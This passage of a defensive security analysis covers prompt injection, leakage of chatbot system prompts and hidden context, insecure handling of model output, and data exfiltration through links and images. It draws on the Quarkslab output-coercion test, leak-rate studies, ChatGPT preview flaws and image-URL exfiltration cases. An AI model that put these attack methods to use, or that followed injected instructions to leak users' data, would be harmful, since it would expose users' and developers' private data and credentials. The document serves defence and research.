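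The third objection is that the conclusion matters less because newer models resist injection better. This is compatible with all four premises. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of the distinct submissions in two public contests succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A model a hundred times more resistant would cut this to 2%, but 10,000 attempts would bring it back to 86%. Better resistance therefore increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, which helps most where attempts are expensive or failed ones trigger an alarm.

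*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, is more pessimistic. It argues that attackers have kept succeeding without much more effort, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade separation that depends on the model. It bases this on the record so far, including years of failed defences for image-recognition models. That record is a fair reason for caution in design, but it does not prove that future defences will fail.

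### Hard cases for the definition

In PIAtlas, every prompt injection gives an instruction, so a false statement alone does not count. Suppose a web page wrongly states that a depot is closed on Thursdays, and an assistant repeats the error. Neither the developer nor the user wanted that result, but if an unwanted result were enough for prompt injection, every mistaken article that a chatbot retrieved would qualify. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that examine seized computers. It makes a similar distinction between a planted claim, which misleads a system that is still working normally, and a planted instruction, which takes over the system's function.

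Instructions and false claims can be hard to tell apart in practice. Breitinger and colleagues observe that a person would check a note that a file is irrelevant, whereas a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. They classify text by its effect on the reader, so a defender cannot always tell from the words alone which kind it is. Defences that look for instructions have nothing to detect in a false claim. False claims often fail too. In one experiment that Breitinger and colleagues cite, planted comments that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. A false claim threatens protected data mainly when an application lets the model use what it has read to decide who may access that data.

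A user may also copy text from a website into a chat without noticing that it contains an injection, which Greshake and colleagues call a user-driven injection. A third party wrote the hostile text and the user is the victim, although the text is in u in the notation ⟨s, u, d⟩, which would make the injection direct. Authorship is the better test here because it determines which protection helps. Limiting an assistant to the user's own data stops a user like Viktor from reaching Ana's record, but it doesn't protect a user who pastes in a stranger's text, because the assistant then follows the stranger's instructions with the user's own access.

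Finally, a user may want the assistant to follow a document's instructions. Ana could ask it to take her through the steps on the returns help page, and an assistant that refused because the steps came from a retrieved document would be broken. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that many agents depend on such instructions, for example in tool descriptions and add-on files that explain how to do a task. An instruction in retrieved text is therefore an injection only when it leads the model beyond what the user or developer wanted from that document. If the help page also contained a line that made the assistant send Ana's address elsewhere, her request to follow the page would not cover that line. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have to determine which of the page's instructions Ana had authorised.

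## Protected data in the chatbot's context

The simplest leak is a reply that contains something from the hidden context. Nobody has to plant a hostile email or find a way to send data outside. The parcel company's chat page keeps the hidden context off Ana's screen, but the model receives all of it, and any part can appear in a reply.

### What the hidden context may hold

The harm of a leak depends on which part of the hidden context gets out.

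A leak of the system prompt alone is often the least damaging kind. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that in 2023 people extracted the system prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI. They obtained a codename, Sydney, and many rules of conduct. The loss is greater for a small developer whose product is little more than a well-written system prompt, because a competitor can copy it.

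Credentials are worse, because they work outside the chat. The system prompt of one popular travel planner contained an access key for Amap, a map service. Anyone who got the planner to repeat its instructions could then use the key at the developer's expense. Deep and colleagues count the 1.5 million access tokens that the agent platform Moltbook lost in 2026 as a prompt leak, but the report they cite describes an exposed database, which is an infrastructure failure.

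Tool descriptions contain no personal data, but they reveal to an attacker what the assistant can do and which inputs it needs. Attackers could exploit a published flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, by using details from the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and take configuration files. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and restrictions before exploiting anything, and recommends watching for such probing. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a firewall for AI applications.

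Retrieved documents can expose other customers' data. The parcel company's document store holds everybody's support emails, and the service account can read them all. If Viktor asks what drivers do when a doorbell is broken, the search for similar passages could return Ana's email reporting her broken doorbell, and the assistant might mention it even though Viktor has injected nothing. A store that returned only what the logged-in customer is allowed to read would have kept Ana's email out of his chat's context. Metadata, such as a document's title, author and location, often comes with the passage and can reveal that a confidential file exists. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* adds that in systems shared by several organisations, attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even with authentication controls in place.

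Some assistants also have a memory, meaning the application saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later contexts. Ana learns nothing new from her own notes, but they become protected data when somebody else uses her account, when the application files a note under the wrong customer, or when a team shares one memory.

### Why OWASP widened the term

OWASP's 2026 list replaced the 2025 entry "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure," ranked eighth. The new entry covers all of the hidden context. According to Invicti, the old name suggested that nothing more follows once an attacker learns the instructions.

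OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse. An attacker who knows the assistant's rules can target an injection better, and one who knows its tools can look for any that have too much power. The severity scale therefore runs from informational to critical, where critical means the disclosure leads to broad data theft or lets an outsider run code on the company's machines.

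The wider term increases the overlap between OWASP's categories, because a leaked access key now fits both hidden context exposure and sensitive information disclosure. OWASP advises developers to assume that hidden context is discoverable and that, as quoted by Invicti, "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". SC Media reports that hidden context should therefore never be the only control over who may do what.

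### How many applications leak

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 publicly accessible applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. The applications varied in popularity, function and category. A program sent each application queries that security communities had already published, repeating each query ten times because replies vary.

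Developers do not publish their system prompts, so the researchers checked suspected leaks with the developer where they could reach one. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten replies to the same query agreed in content and two researchers, reviewing the logs separately, confirmed it.

By this test, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked system prompt content, and the rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. The test can err in both directions. It would count a leak if a model used its role to make up the same plausible instructions seven times. It would also miss a real leak that appeared in only one reply out of ten, although an attacker needs only one. The sample consists of applications that developers built on public platforms, so the rate among companies' own support assistants could be quite different.

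Most applications in the sample leaked, and all of those revealed how they did their task in enough detail for somebody to copy them. Far fewer revealed anything worse. About 5.1% exposed details of their workflows and tools, 4.7% exposed private documents, and 2.9% exposed the developer's name, email address, telephone number or home address. Access secrets such as keys appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications.

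About 52% of the leaking applications, or some 553, had a system prompt that told the model not to disclose its instructions. That figure does not by itself show that such instructions are useless, because a fair comparison needs the share among the 136 applications that did not leak. It does set a limit on how much they help. Even if all 136 had such an instruction, 553 of 689 instructed applications still leaked:

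553 / (553 + 136) ≈ 80%

At best, the instruction protected one application in five.

All six platforms acknowledged the findings. Alibaba and Baidu rated them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four assigned no rating. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's public policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly.

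### Why an instruction is not an access control

The parcel company's database rejects any query for the payroll from a driver's account, however the query is worded, so the payroll never leaves the database.

An instruction to keep something confidential can take effect only after the model has received the secret, and it may have no effect at all. The instruction is more text in the same context, and it only makes some responses less likely. OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure recommends such restrictions as a partial measure but warns that models may not always follow them.

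Yang and colleagues looked inside models for the reason. The weight αⱼ that attention gives to token j comes from a score zⱼ, which measures how well the token matches what the model is working out at that point:

αⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zᵢ)

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7 times its weight, and one that scores 4 points higher gets about 55 times. In successful attacks, weight moved from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's message during the first part of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift and attribute it to the message's tokens matching better and the exponential enlarging that advantage.

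The proposed mitigation, AREA (attention re-anchoring), adds a soft prompt after the defensive instruction. A soft prompt consists of lists of numbers like those that represent tokens, but these lists don't correspond to words. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model itself, until the model attends to the defensive instruction again.

The researchers compared AREA with seven earlier defences on LeakBench, a benchmark they built from real system prompts. Defences that added wording to the system prompt kept applications useful but stopped few leaks. Those that checked replies, or replaced the system prompt with a soft prompt, stopped more leaks but made the applications less useful. AREA resisted leaks as well as the two strongest soft-prompt methods, but its usability was more than 33% higher on average and it took about a third as long to optimise.

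AREA's success is some evidence that attention drift is a cause of leaks rather than a side effect. But only whoever runs the model can install AREA, so the parcel company, which rents its model, would have to ask the provider. AREA also strengthens an instruction without making it an access control, because the secret is still in the context and the model's compliance is still probabilistic.

### The Quarkslab case

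An assistant can protect its system prompt well and still leak nearly everything else. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised test attack by the security company Quarkslab on a client's support assistant before its release. The testers made more than two hundred attempts. The first 129 all asked the assistant to say something about itself, and all of them failed.

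The testers then stopped asking for information and instead specified the form of the answer. Attempt 131 produced internal data. PIAtlas classifies this technique as output coercion. It is rare in the benchmarks, so a developer who tests against them will seldom try it.

The assistant disclosed how it divided work among its component agents, which tools it called and with what inputs, the output of its safety classifier, and retrieved documents with their metadata. Some of these documents were internal procedures for support staff. The assistant did not disclose its system prompt, so it would have passed a test that covered only system prompt leakage, OWASP's old category.

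According to El Yadini, the system prompt's rule against disclosure applied to the question and not to the answer. To show this without exposing the client, Quarkslab built an imitation of the assistant for a fictional health insurer, in which the server passed the model's output to the customer unchanged. The imitation is simpler than the real assistant, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because the testers did not know which model the client used. It demonstrates the mechanism but gives no success rate. LangChain, the open-source framework on which the client had built the assistant, was connecting the model to its tools as it normally does, so the case is not evidence against the framework.

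Given this diagnosis, checking the reply is a natural fix. Raw tool output and classifier labels should never appear in an answer to a customer, and ordinary code can look for them. Preventing the assistant from retrieving the staff procedures would also have kept it from disclosing them, so El Yadini goes too far in calling output filtering "the only fix that holds".

### Checks on the reply

A reply check runs in the application after the model has finished and before the user receives anything. The most basic kind searches the reply for exact matches with a list of secrets or the text of the system prompt. It reliably stops a credential that appears word for word, but misses the same information when it is reworded or encoded. It can only protect what somebody has put on the list.

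Pattern checks work like the parcel company's data-loss scanner. They can catch secrets that nobody listed, such as a new access key in a known format. OWASP suggests them for finding and blacking out confidential content. They miss internal procedures, which have no particular format, and like the scanner they cannot determine whose address a reply is allowed to contain.

A developer can also place a unique, meaningless string in the hidden context and block any reply that contains it. This works like the canary tokens that Moore planted in prompts. This check catches a reply that copies the whole context, but not one that repeats a single paragraph without the string.

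A second model can judge what the reply means and may recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly blocks 1% of replies and the parcel company sends 50,000 a day, 500 good replies a day never reach customers. An attacker can also influence the reply, so the second model is reading untrusted text. Deep and colleagues insist that any such judge run entirely outside the user's influence, because otherwise persistent attackers will eventually get past it, as they do with the first model.

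An evaluation from April 2026 compared defences under sustained attack. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They put three invented credentials into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters off. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and revised its approach based on the replies. Each credential in a reply scored 0.30, the chatbot's name 0.10, and each run of seven or more words from the system prompt 0.05. Each attack campaign ended at a score of 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

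| Defence | How it works | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Fixed rules and a second model block suspicious messages | 39 |
| Security rules | The system prompt forbids disclosure | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Priority levels | The system prompt ranks itself above the user's message | 247 |
| Rules at both ends | The security rules open and close the system prompt | 277 |
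| Reply filter | Code blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt | Not in 500 rounds |
| All six together | | Not in 500 rounds |

The weaker defences looked more effective in short tests than in long ones. Placing rules at both ends, for example, resulted in a leak rate of 0.4% over the first 25 rounds but 3.8% over 277.

Deep and colleagues repeated the 500-round test three times with the reply filter alone and three times with all defences together, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000, so the total probably covers only one of the two set-ups.) But the filter and the scoring both search for exact text, so a reply that disclosed a credential in an encoded form would pass the filter and also score zero. The design therefore nearly guarantees the result, which mostly confirms that the filter blocks the strings it was written to block.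 The researchers acknowledge that both components miss reworded and encoded leaks. They also observed the attacker learning from how refusals varied, even though no reply contained a secret, and no filter of this kind can stop that.

The paper also gives too little attention to how well the defences worked together. With every defence except the reply filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. One credential would have scored 0.30, so none appeared in recognisable form. This combination did much better than any single defence except the filter. The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" holds for this combination only if leaking a fragment of the instructions counts as a break.

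The researchers also tested three commercial models with their normal safeguards and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached full disclosure within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three credentials in one reply. Each model was its own attacker, so Claude's slower leak may reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defender.

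### Keeping secrets out of the context

An attacker cannot extract a string from a model that never received it. Deep and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts and to move sensitive operations into separate services that the model reaches through tools. In the travel planner, the tool's code would add the map key when it contacted the map service, so the model could request and receive a route without seeing the key. The parcel company's application already holds the service account's password and the key for the model provider without putting either in the context.

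An obvious objection is that an assistant with no private data is useless. Ana wants to know where her parcel is, and the model cannot tell her without her record. But her record differs from a password in who may have it. No customer may have the service account's password, whereas Ana is entitled to her own address. The rule can therefore be more exact: the context should contain only what the person chatting may read. If C is the data in the context and A(u) is the data that user u may receive, then

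C ⊆ A(u)

ensures that no reply to u discloses protected data from the context, however badly the model behaves. It ensures this for replies to u only, and Ana's data could still reach a third party by another path.

Some tasks depend on data that the user isn't allowed to see. Ordinary code can often process the data and pass only the result to the chatbot. If the parcel company has a confidential limit for automatic refunds, a program can compare Ana's claim with it and add "approve" or "refer to staff" to the context. An assistant that arranges meetings can work from a list of free hours, without everyone's diary entries. Each result still reveals a little about the underlying data, but much less than the data itself would.

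Moving confidential data into code doesn't work when the model has to interpret that data. Suppose a homeowner uses an assistant to negotiate with buyers. The lowest acceptable price can go into code that rejects any offer below it. But the assistant needs the homeowner's notes on why the sale is urgent to judge which concessions are worth making, and it is chatting directly with the buyer. The homeowner can leave the notes out and accept a less effective negotiator, or include them and rely on reply checks that may miss a paraphrase.

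## Insecure output handling

Checking a reply can catch information that should not leave the application. Model output can also do damage through the software that receives it, because browsers and databases treat some text as instructions. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this flaw as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before the application passes it on.

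The underlying mistake is trusting the model's output. A developer who would never run a stranger's text as code runs the model's text, although a stranger may have steered the model. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions. Viktor, for example, reached database queries through the assistant. According to OWASP's *LLM02*, the 2023 entry on the same flaw, the harm grows if the model has privileges that its users lack, as the assistant does through its service account.

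### Prompt injection, overreliance and output handling

Insecure output handling is a fault in the software that receives the model's output, whereas prompt injection is a fault in what steers the model. Overreliance is a person's mistake in believing a wrong answer. For example, if the assistant tells Ana that her parcel will come on Wednesday when her record lists Thursday, she may stay at home for nothing. The chat page has handled that reply correctly, and no check on the reply's format would have helped her.

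The distinction between insecure output handling and misinformation is less clear when a program acts on a wrong answer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 entry on misinformation includes false output that influences an automated workflow. Suppose the parcel assistant can issue refunds and pays a customer €40 instead of €14. If the company's code had the correct amount but didn't check the refund against it, the company handled the output insecurely. If no system recorded what the customer was owed, the code couldn't have checked the refund, and the error belongs under misinformation.

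Insecure output handling can do harm even when there is no attacker and no one deceives the model. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat-style database tool to delete every table, the model writes the query, and the application runs it. In another, a chatbot passes its response unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension then shuts down for maintenance.

Conversely, a deceived model may do little harm. Security engineers call a place where output takes effect a sink. For a given sink,

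P(harm) = P(harmful output) × P(the sink acts on it, given harmful output)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 hostile messages make the model put a script, a small program for the browser, into its reply. A page that runs scripts in replies would run all 200, while a page that displays replies as plain text would only show some odd-looking code. Training can reduce the chance that the model writes a script, but correctly fixing how the page handles replies can reduce the chance that the script runs to zero. OWASP's 2026 advice to restrict what a model's outputs may reach also aims to limit what happens after the model produces a harmful output.

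However, the right repair depends on the harm. A page that displays all output as text would still show Ana's address to Viktor, because an address is harmless text to a browser. The sink to repair in his case is the parcel tool, which should reject any customer number other than the logged-in customer's.

### The main sinks

A developer who inserts a chatbot's reply directly into a web page assumes that it contains only words and harmless formatting. The browser cannot distinguish the developer's markup from the model's, so it runs a script from either. This is cross-site scripting, one of the oldest flaws on the web. The script can read whatever the page can read, including the user's other conversations. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, cites a chat program for ChatGPT that allowed cross-site scripting because it checked what users typed but not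 what the model returned. The established fix is encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters.

OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a rule sent with a web page that restricts which outside addresses the page may contact. The policy can block scripts as well, which limits the damage if a developer forgets to encode a reply.

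When a developer inserts a model's output into a database query, they assume the text will stay within the part of the query meant for it. If it doesn't, the query may return other people's records. A parameterised query prevents this if the model supplies only a value, such as a surname, but not if the model writes the whole query, because then there is no fixed command to protect. For that case, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure Output Handling* advises against running the model's SQL directly and recommends strict query builders, in which ordinary code assembles the query from approved parts.

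A strict output schema serves the same purpose. It lists the fields the model may fill in and the values each field may take. The parcel tool could accept two fields, a task ("status" or "delivery date") and a position in the logged-in customer's list of parcels. If Ana has three parcels, the model can produce only 2 × 3 = 6 valid requests, and none of them involves anyone else's parcels. A free-text field would weaken this protection because the schema would not restrict what the model writes in it.

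Some assistants write commands or programs that the application runs immediately. The developer assumes the code does what the user asked. If it does something else, it can read any file the application's account can read, including files with passwords, and may send them elsewhere. OWASP's first example of insecure output handling is output passed directly to a system shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

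The safest fix is not to run the output. If the product depends on running it, the usual fix is a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds no secrets and cannot access other systems. The sandbox must block every outbound path. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT's code execution environment still had a hidden path to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use that path to leak a user's messages and uploaded files.

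A company may let a model write part of an email and insert the text into a template. The developer assumes the text is only prose, but many email programs render any HTML it contains. In OWASP's scenario, the text includes a script, which would run only in a vulnerable email program. A false link is the more practical danger because the email comes from the company, so a customer may follow the link and enter a password. The fix is to encode the model's text for HTML and have ordinary code supply the links and the recipient's address.

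A **terminal** is the text window where developers type commands and where many coding assistants run. Some character sequences printed there act as instructions to the terminal, though developers tend to assume that printing text is harmless. These sequences can change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. MITRE warns that they can also create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code.

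Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35651* describes a related flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent program. Text from outside tools could alter how an approval request appeared on screen, so the user might approve something other than what was shown. The flaw scored 5.3 out of 10 for severity and had no direct effect on confidentiality, although a mistaken approval could lead to a disclosure later. The misleading text came from tools rather than a model, but the repair for both is to remove control characters or print them visibly.

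### Encoding on the parcel company's reply page

Suppose Ana asks how to label a parcel that she is sending back, and the model replies:

`Write <name> and <b>FRAGILE</b> on the label.`

Angle brackets mark tags, the formatting instructions in HTML. If the application inserts the reply into the page unchanged, the browser treats `<name>` as an unknown tag and displays nothing for it, and treats `<b>` as the start of bold type. Ana therefore sees "Write and **FRAGILE** on the label". The model's text has acted as markup, even though nobody attacked her.

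To repair this, the application makes three replacements before it inserts the reply:

| Character | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `&` | `&amp;` |
| `<` | `&lt;` |
| `>` | `&gt;` |

The ampersand has to come first. Otherwise the application would encode the ampersands in its own replacements, and Ana would see the codes instead of the brackets. The page now receives:

`Write &lt;name&gt; and &lt;b&gt;FRAGILE&lt;/b&gt; on the label.`

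The browser displays the brackets and the letters between them as the model wrote them. It would also display a script tag as text, whatever the script contained.

The company still wants delivery dates in bold. It can have the model put two asterisks on each side of a date. The company's code then encodes the whole reply before turning each pair of asterisks into a bold tag, so every tag in the reply comes from that code. Links and images need a further check, because an address can cause harm even when the markup around it is correct.

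Each sink needs its own fix. Many HTML encoders also replace apostrophes, so "O'Brien" becomes "O&amp;#39;Brien". A browser displays this as the right name, but a database would search for the literal characters and find no such customer. OWASP therefore recommends encoding output according to where the application will use it, which usually means encoding it just before it enters each sink.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT's HTML preview

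Encoding cannot protect a feature that exists to run the model's code. ChatGPT's HTML preview turns a block of code in a conversation into a small working web page. OpenAI embeds this page in a sandboxed frame at a separate web address so that it cannot read the surrounding conversation. Willison (2026) explains in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that the sandbox has to stay strict because untrusted code could otherwise use OpenAI's services and reach private data.

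In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs showed that a shared ChatGPT conversation could take over the account of a signed-in user who opened its link. In *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) reports that, in tests between separate accounts, their code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send data from it to an outside server. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October and did not report any real-world misuse. OpenAI rated it P1, its most serious category, fixed it on 26 October and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison considered a bit cheap for such a serious flaw.

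The preview's sandbox worked, but a component in the main ChatGPT page accepted messages without checking who had sent them. These messages could contain HTML, which the component added to the trusted page without sandboxing it. ChatGPT's content security policy blocked most scripts, but the researchers bypassed it through an outside site that the policy allowed. The Hacker News points out that blocking only this site would still have let the preview insert HTML into the main page. OpenAI fixed the flaw by making the page reject the messages.

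A message from a sandbox is therefore also untrusted output, and whatever receives it needs the same checks as any other sink. The attack did not require the victim's model to do anything, so output handling failed without any prompt injection in the victim's chat. The login system did not block the code because it used the victim's own valid session.

Check Point found a flaw in the same preview that bypassed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outbound requests. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and it became public on 5 November. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed them and exempted them from its restrictions. An attacker could use this to steal chat data or show a fake update that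 delivered malware. In the desktop application, data could leave without user action.

The design error was to guard one route to an ability the sandbox should not have granted. Removing the permission closes every route that depends on it, including those the developers have not thought of. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were separate vulnerabilities in the same component, so OpenAI's September fix gave no assurance about the one Parameter Labs reported a month later.

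Rendered HTML can also mislead people even when it stays isolated. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign that Push Security disclosed in May. Attackers used a shared page on ChatGPT's real web address to show a fake outage notice urging visitors to download a program. Better isolation would not have prevented this, because the deception relied on visitors' trust in the address.

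### The fall to tenth place

OWASP ranked insecure output handling second in 2023, fifth in its 2025 list and tenth in 2026. The entry's scope grew between the last two lists. Invicti reports that it now covers terminals, code editors and programs that automatically load outside resources named in model output. Respan, which sells tests of AI agents, says in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10* that the entry also covers insecure code that assistants generate at scale.

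Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the entry fell because "everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". This explanation fits excessive agency, which rose to third as companies gave their assistants more tools. It fits hidden context exposure and weaknesses in document search less well, because both slipped one place in 2026 and still passed output handling.

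Classification may be part of the reason. MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under its entry for unvalidated AI output and directs them to older categories, such as code injection. Public databases may therefore list a chatbot's failure to encode its replies as ordinary cross-site scripting, with little to connect it to a language model, and OWASP's classifiers could miss it. Classification would not explain how practitioners voted, though, and the vote counted for most of the result. Practitioners may worry less about a flaw they know how to fix.

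### Ordinary web security, or something new?

MITRE gives the best support for treating this as an old problem. It observes that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look like typical injection flaws, except that the input comes from a model instead of directly from an attacker. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores hostile text safely but later pastes it into a query. On this view, the model is one more place untrusted text passes through. The repairs support this view, since web developers used encoding, parameterised queries and sandboxes long before chatbots. So do the two preview flaws, which were both errors in web application design.

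Unlike a database, which returns stored text as it received it, a model can write text that nobody typed. A filter that searches users' messages for scripts will miss a script that the model writes from an ordinary-looking description. MITRE warns that developers may overestimate input filtering and the model's training. Checks at the sink are therefore more important, but they work the same way.

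ReversingLabs' article includes two other arguments that the problem is new, but they prove less than they seem to. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out that models have no equivalent of a parameterised query. This affects a model's input, but its output goes to programs that, as Respan explains, can distinguish a command from a value or markup from text. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew each time. Encoding doesn't need that approval because it applies to every reply, including those nobody has foreseen.

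Language models do change the problem when an application needs the output to be a command. Web developers could usually treat a customer's text as a name or a message and never as code, but a coding assistant or an HTML preview would be useless under that rule. Suppose the parcel company's managers ask questions about deliveries in plain English and a model writes the SQL. A query that counts late parcels by depot and one that lists every customer's home address are both valid SQL, so encoding can't block one and allow the other. The company has to decide which questions the tool may answer, and if it needs only totals, it can run the queries on a copy of the data without names or addresses.

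## Links and images as a way out for data

Encoding keeps a browser from treating the model's text as markup, but a correctly encoded reply can still send data to an outsider. The assistant's reply to Ana about her late parcel included a link to the tracking page and a small map image. Each has a web address, which the browser must send to a server to open the link or load the image.

### What a request gives away

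A web address begins with the name of a site, which directs the request to the right server. The rest specifies what that server should return. For Ana's map, it might include the depot's number and the size of the picture. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

Senders of bulk email rely on the same principle. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* describes emails with an image whose address is unique to one recipient and one message. If anything requests that image, the sender knows that the recipient has opened the email. The sender already knows what the address contains, having written it. In a chatbot's reply, however, the model writes the address and can include anything from the context. If a prompt injection makes the model put Ana's telephone number in an address on an attacker's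 site, the attacker gets the number when something requests that address.

A link transmits nothing until the user clicks it. An image is more dangerous because the browser requests it automatically when displaying the reply (Microsoft, 2025). Avoiding unfamiliar links therefore does not protect a user against data leaks through images.

Messaging services can make a link as dangerous as an image. Willison's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024) explains that Slack and Discord fetch any address posted in a chat to show its title and a preview picture. If a chatbot posts the address, the preview can leak data before anybody clicks. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that the agent program OpenClaw was exposed to this leak under its default Telegram settings.

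| Where the address appears | What requests it | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | The user's browser | Click the link |
| Image in a reply | The user's browser | Open the reply |
| Message in a service with previews | The messaging service's servers | Nothing |
| Page that the assistant reads | Usually the AI provider's servers | Nothing |

Developers can prevent leaks through link previews by turning the previews off. OpenClaw has a setting for this in Telegram, and an app that posts to Slack can disable previews for its messages. A content security policy would not help, because only browsers enforce it and the messaging service's servers request the preview. An assistant protected by such a policy on a web page therefore loses that protection when a developer moves it to Slack, even if its code stays the same.

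### Why the firewall allows the request

Ana is at home when her browser requests the map image, so the request never passes through the parcel company's firewall. An employee's request from the office does pass through it, but looks like any other visit to a website. Most companies let staff visit sites that nobody has individually approved, and encryption hides the part of the address after the site's name. A firewall that decrypted the traffic would find a request for an image with a long string of characters in its address, but many harmless images have addresses like that too.

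When the AI provider's servers make the request, the customer's equipment cannot inspect it. Radware, a security company, described this problem in ZombieAgent, its name for a group of ChatGPT flaws that could leak data from connected services such as Gmail. According to KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*, the data left from OpenAI's cloud, so no traffic crossed the customer's network and no firewall raised an alert. Radware has a commercial interest in such warnings, but this one follows from where the request starts.

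### The repairs of 2023 to 2025

In April 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported to Microsoft and OpenAI that their chatbots could leak data through images. Willison (2023) noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that Roman Samoilenko described the same problem in ChatGPT that month. Rehberger's demonstration against Microsoft's Bing Chat needed only text on a web page the user was discussing with the chatbot. That text could have come from a reader's comment or an advertisement.

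Microsoft responded with a content security policy, which allowed the browser to request images only from a list of permitted sites. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* reports that the list contained only a few of Microsoft's own sites, which Bing Chat needed for features such as image creation. Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that the fix was in place, and he later dated the fix to May.

This defence works even if the attacker has complete control over the model's reply. The model can still write the image's address, but the browser never sends the request. Microsoft calls this kind of defence deterministic, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whereas a probabilistic defence only makes success less likely. The guarantee does not extend to links that the user clicks, because the policy only covers what the page loads.

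Microsoft and Anthropic addressed the problem in their chatbots, but OpenAI initially decided not to fix it, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. In December 2023, eight months after the report, OpenAI added a check to ChatGPT's web page. Before displaying an image, the page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, and it left the image out if the server classified the address as unsafe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes this as a step in the right direction, but incomplete. OpenAI did not publish its criteria, and some images from arbitrary sites still loaded.

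The check also protected only the web page, because each ChatGPT app had to request it separately. Rehberger warned at the time that the iPhone app lacked it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same gap. If OpenAI's servers had removed unsafe images before sending replies, every app would have been protected from its first day.

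Even where the check ran, it allowed any URL on certain trusted sites. In October 2024 Rehberger reported that outsiders could read incoming requests on some of these sites. Some of these gaps were still open in 2025, when Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* urged OpenAI to restrict and publish the list of trusted sites. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated but not every leak. Radware reported the ZombieAgent attack in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

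### Why lists of approved sites fall short

A company that puts a site on an approved list is trusting the site's owner. But data can leak to anyone who can read what the site receives, and on many large sites that includes anyone with an account.

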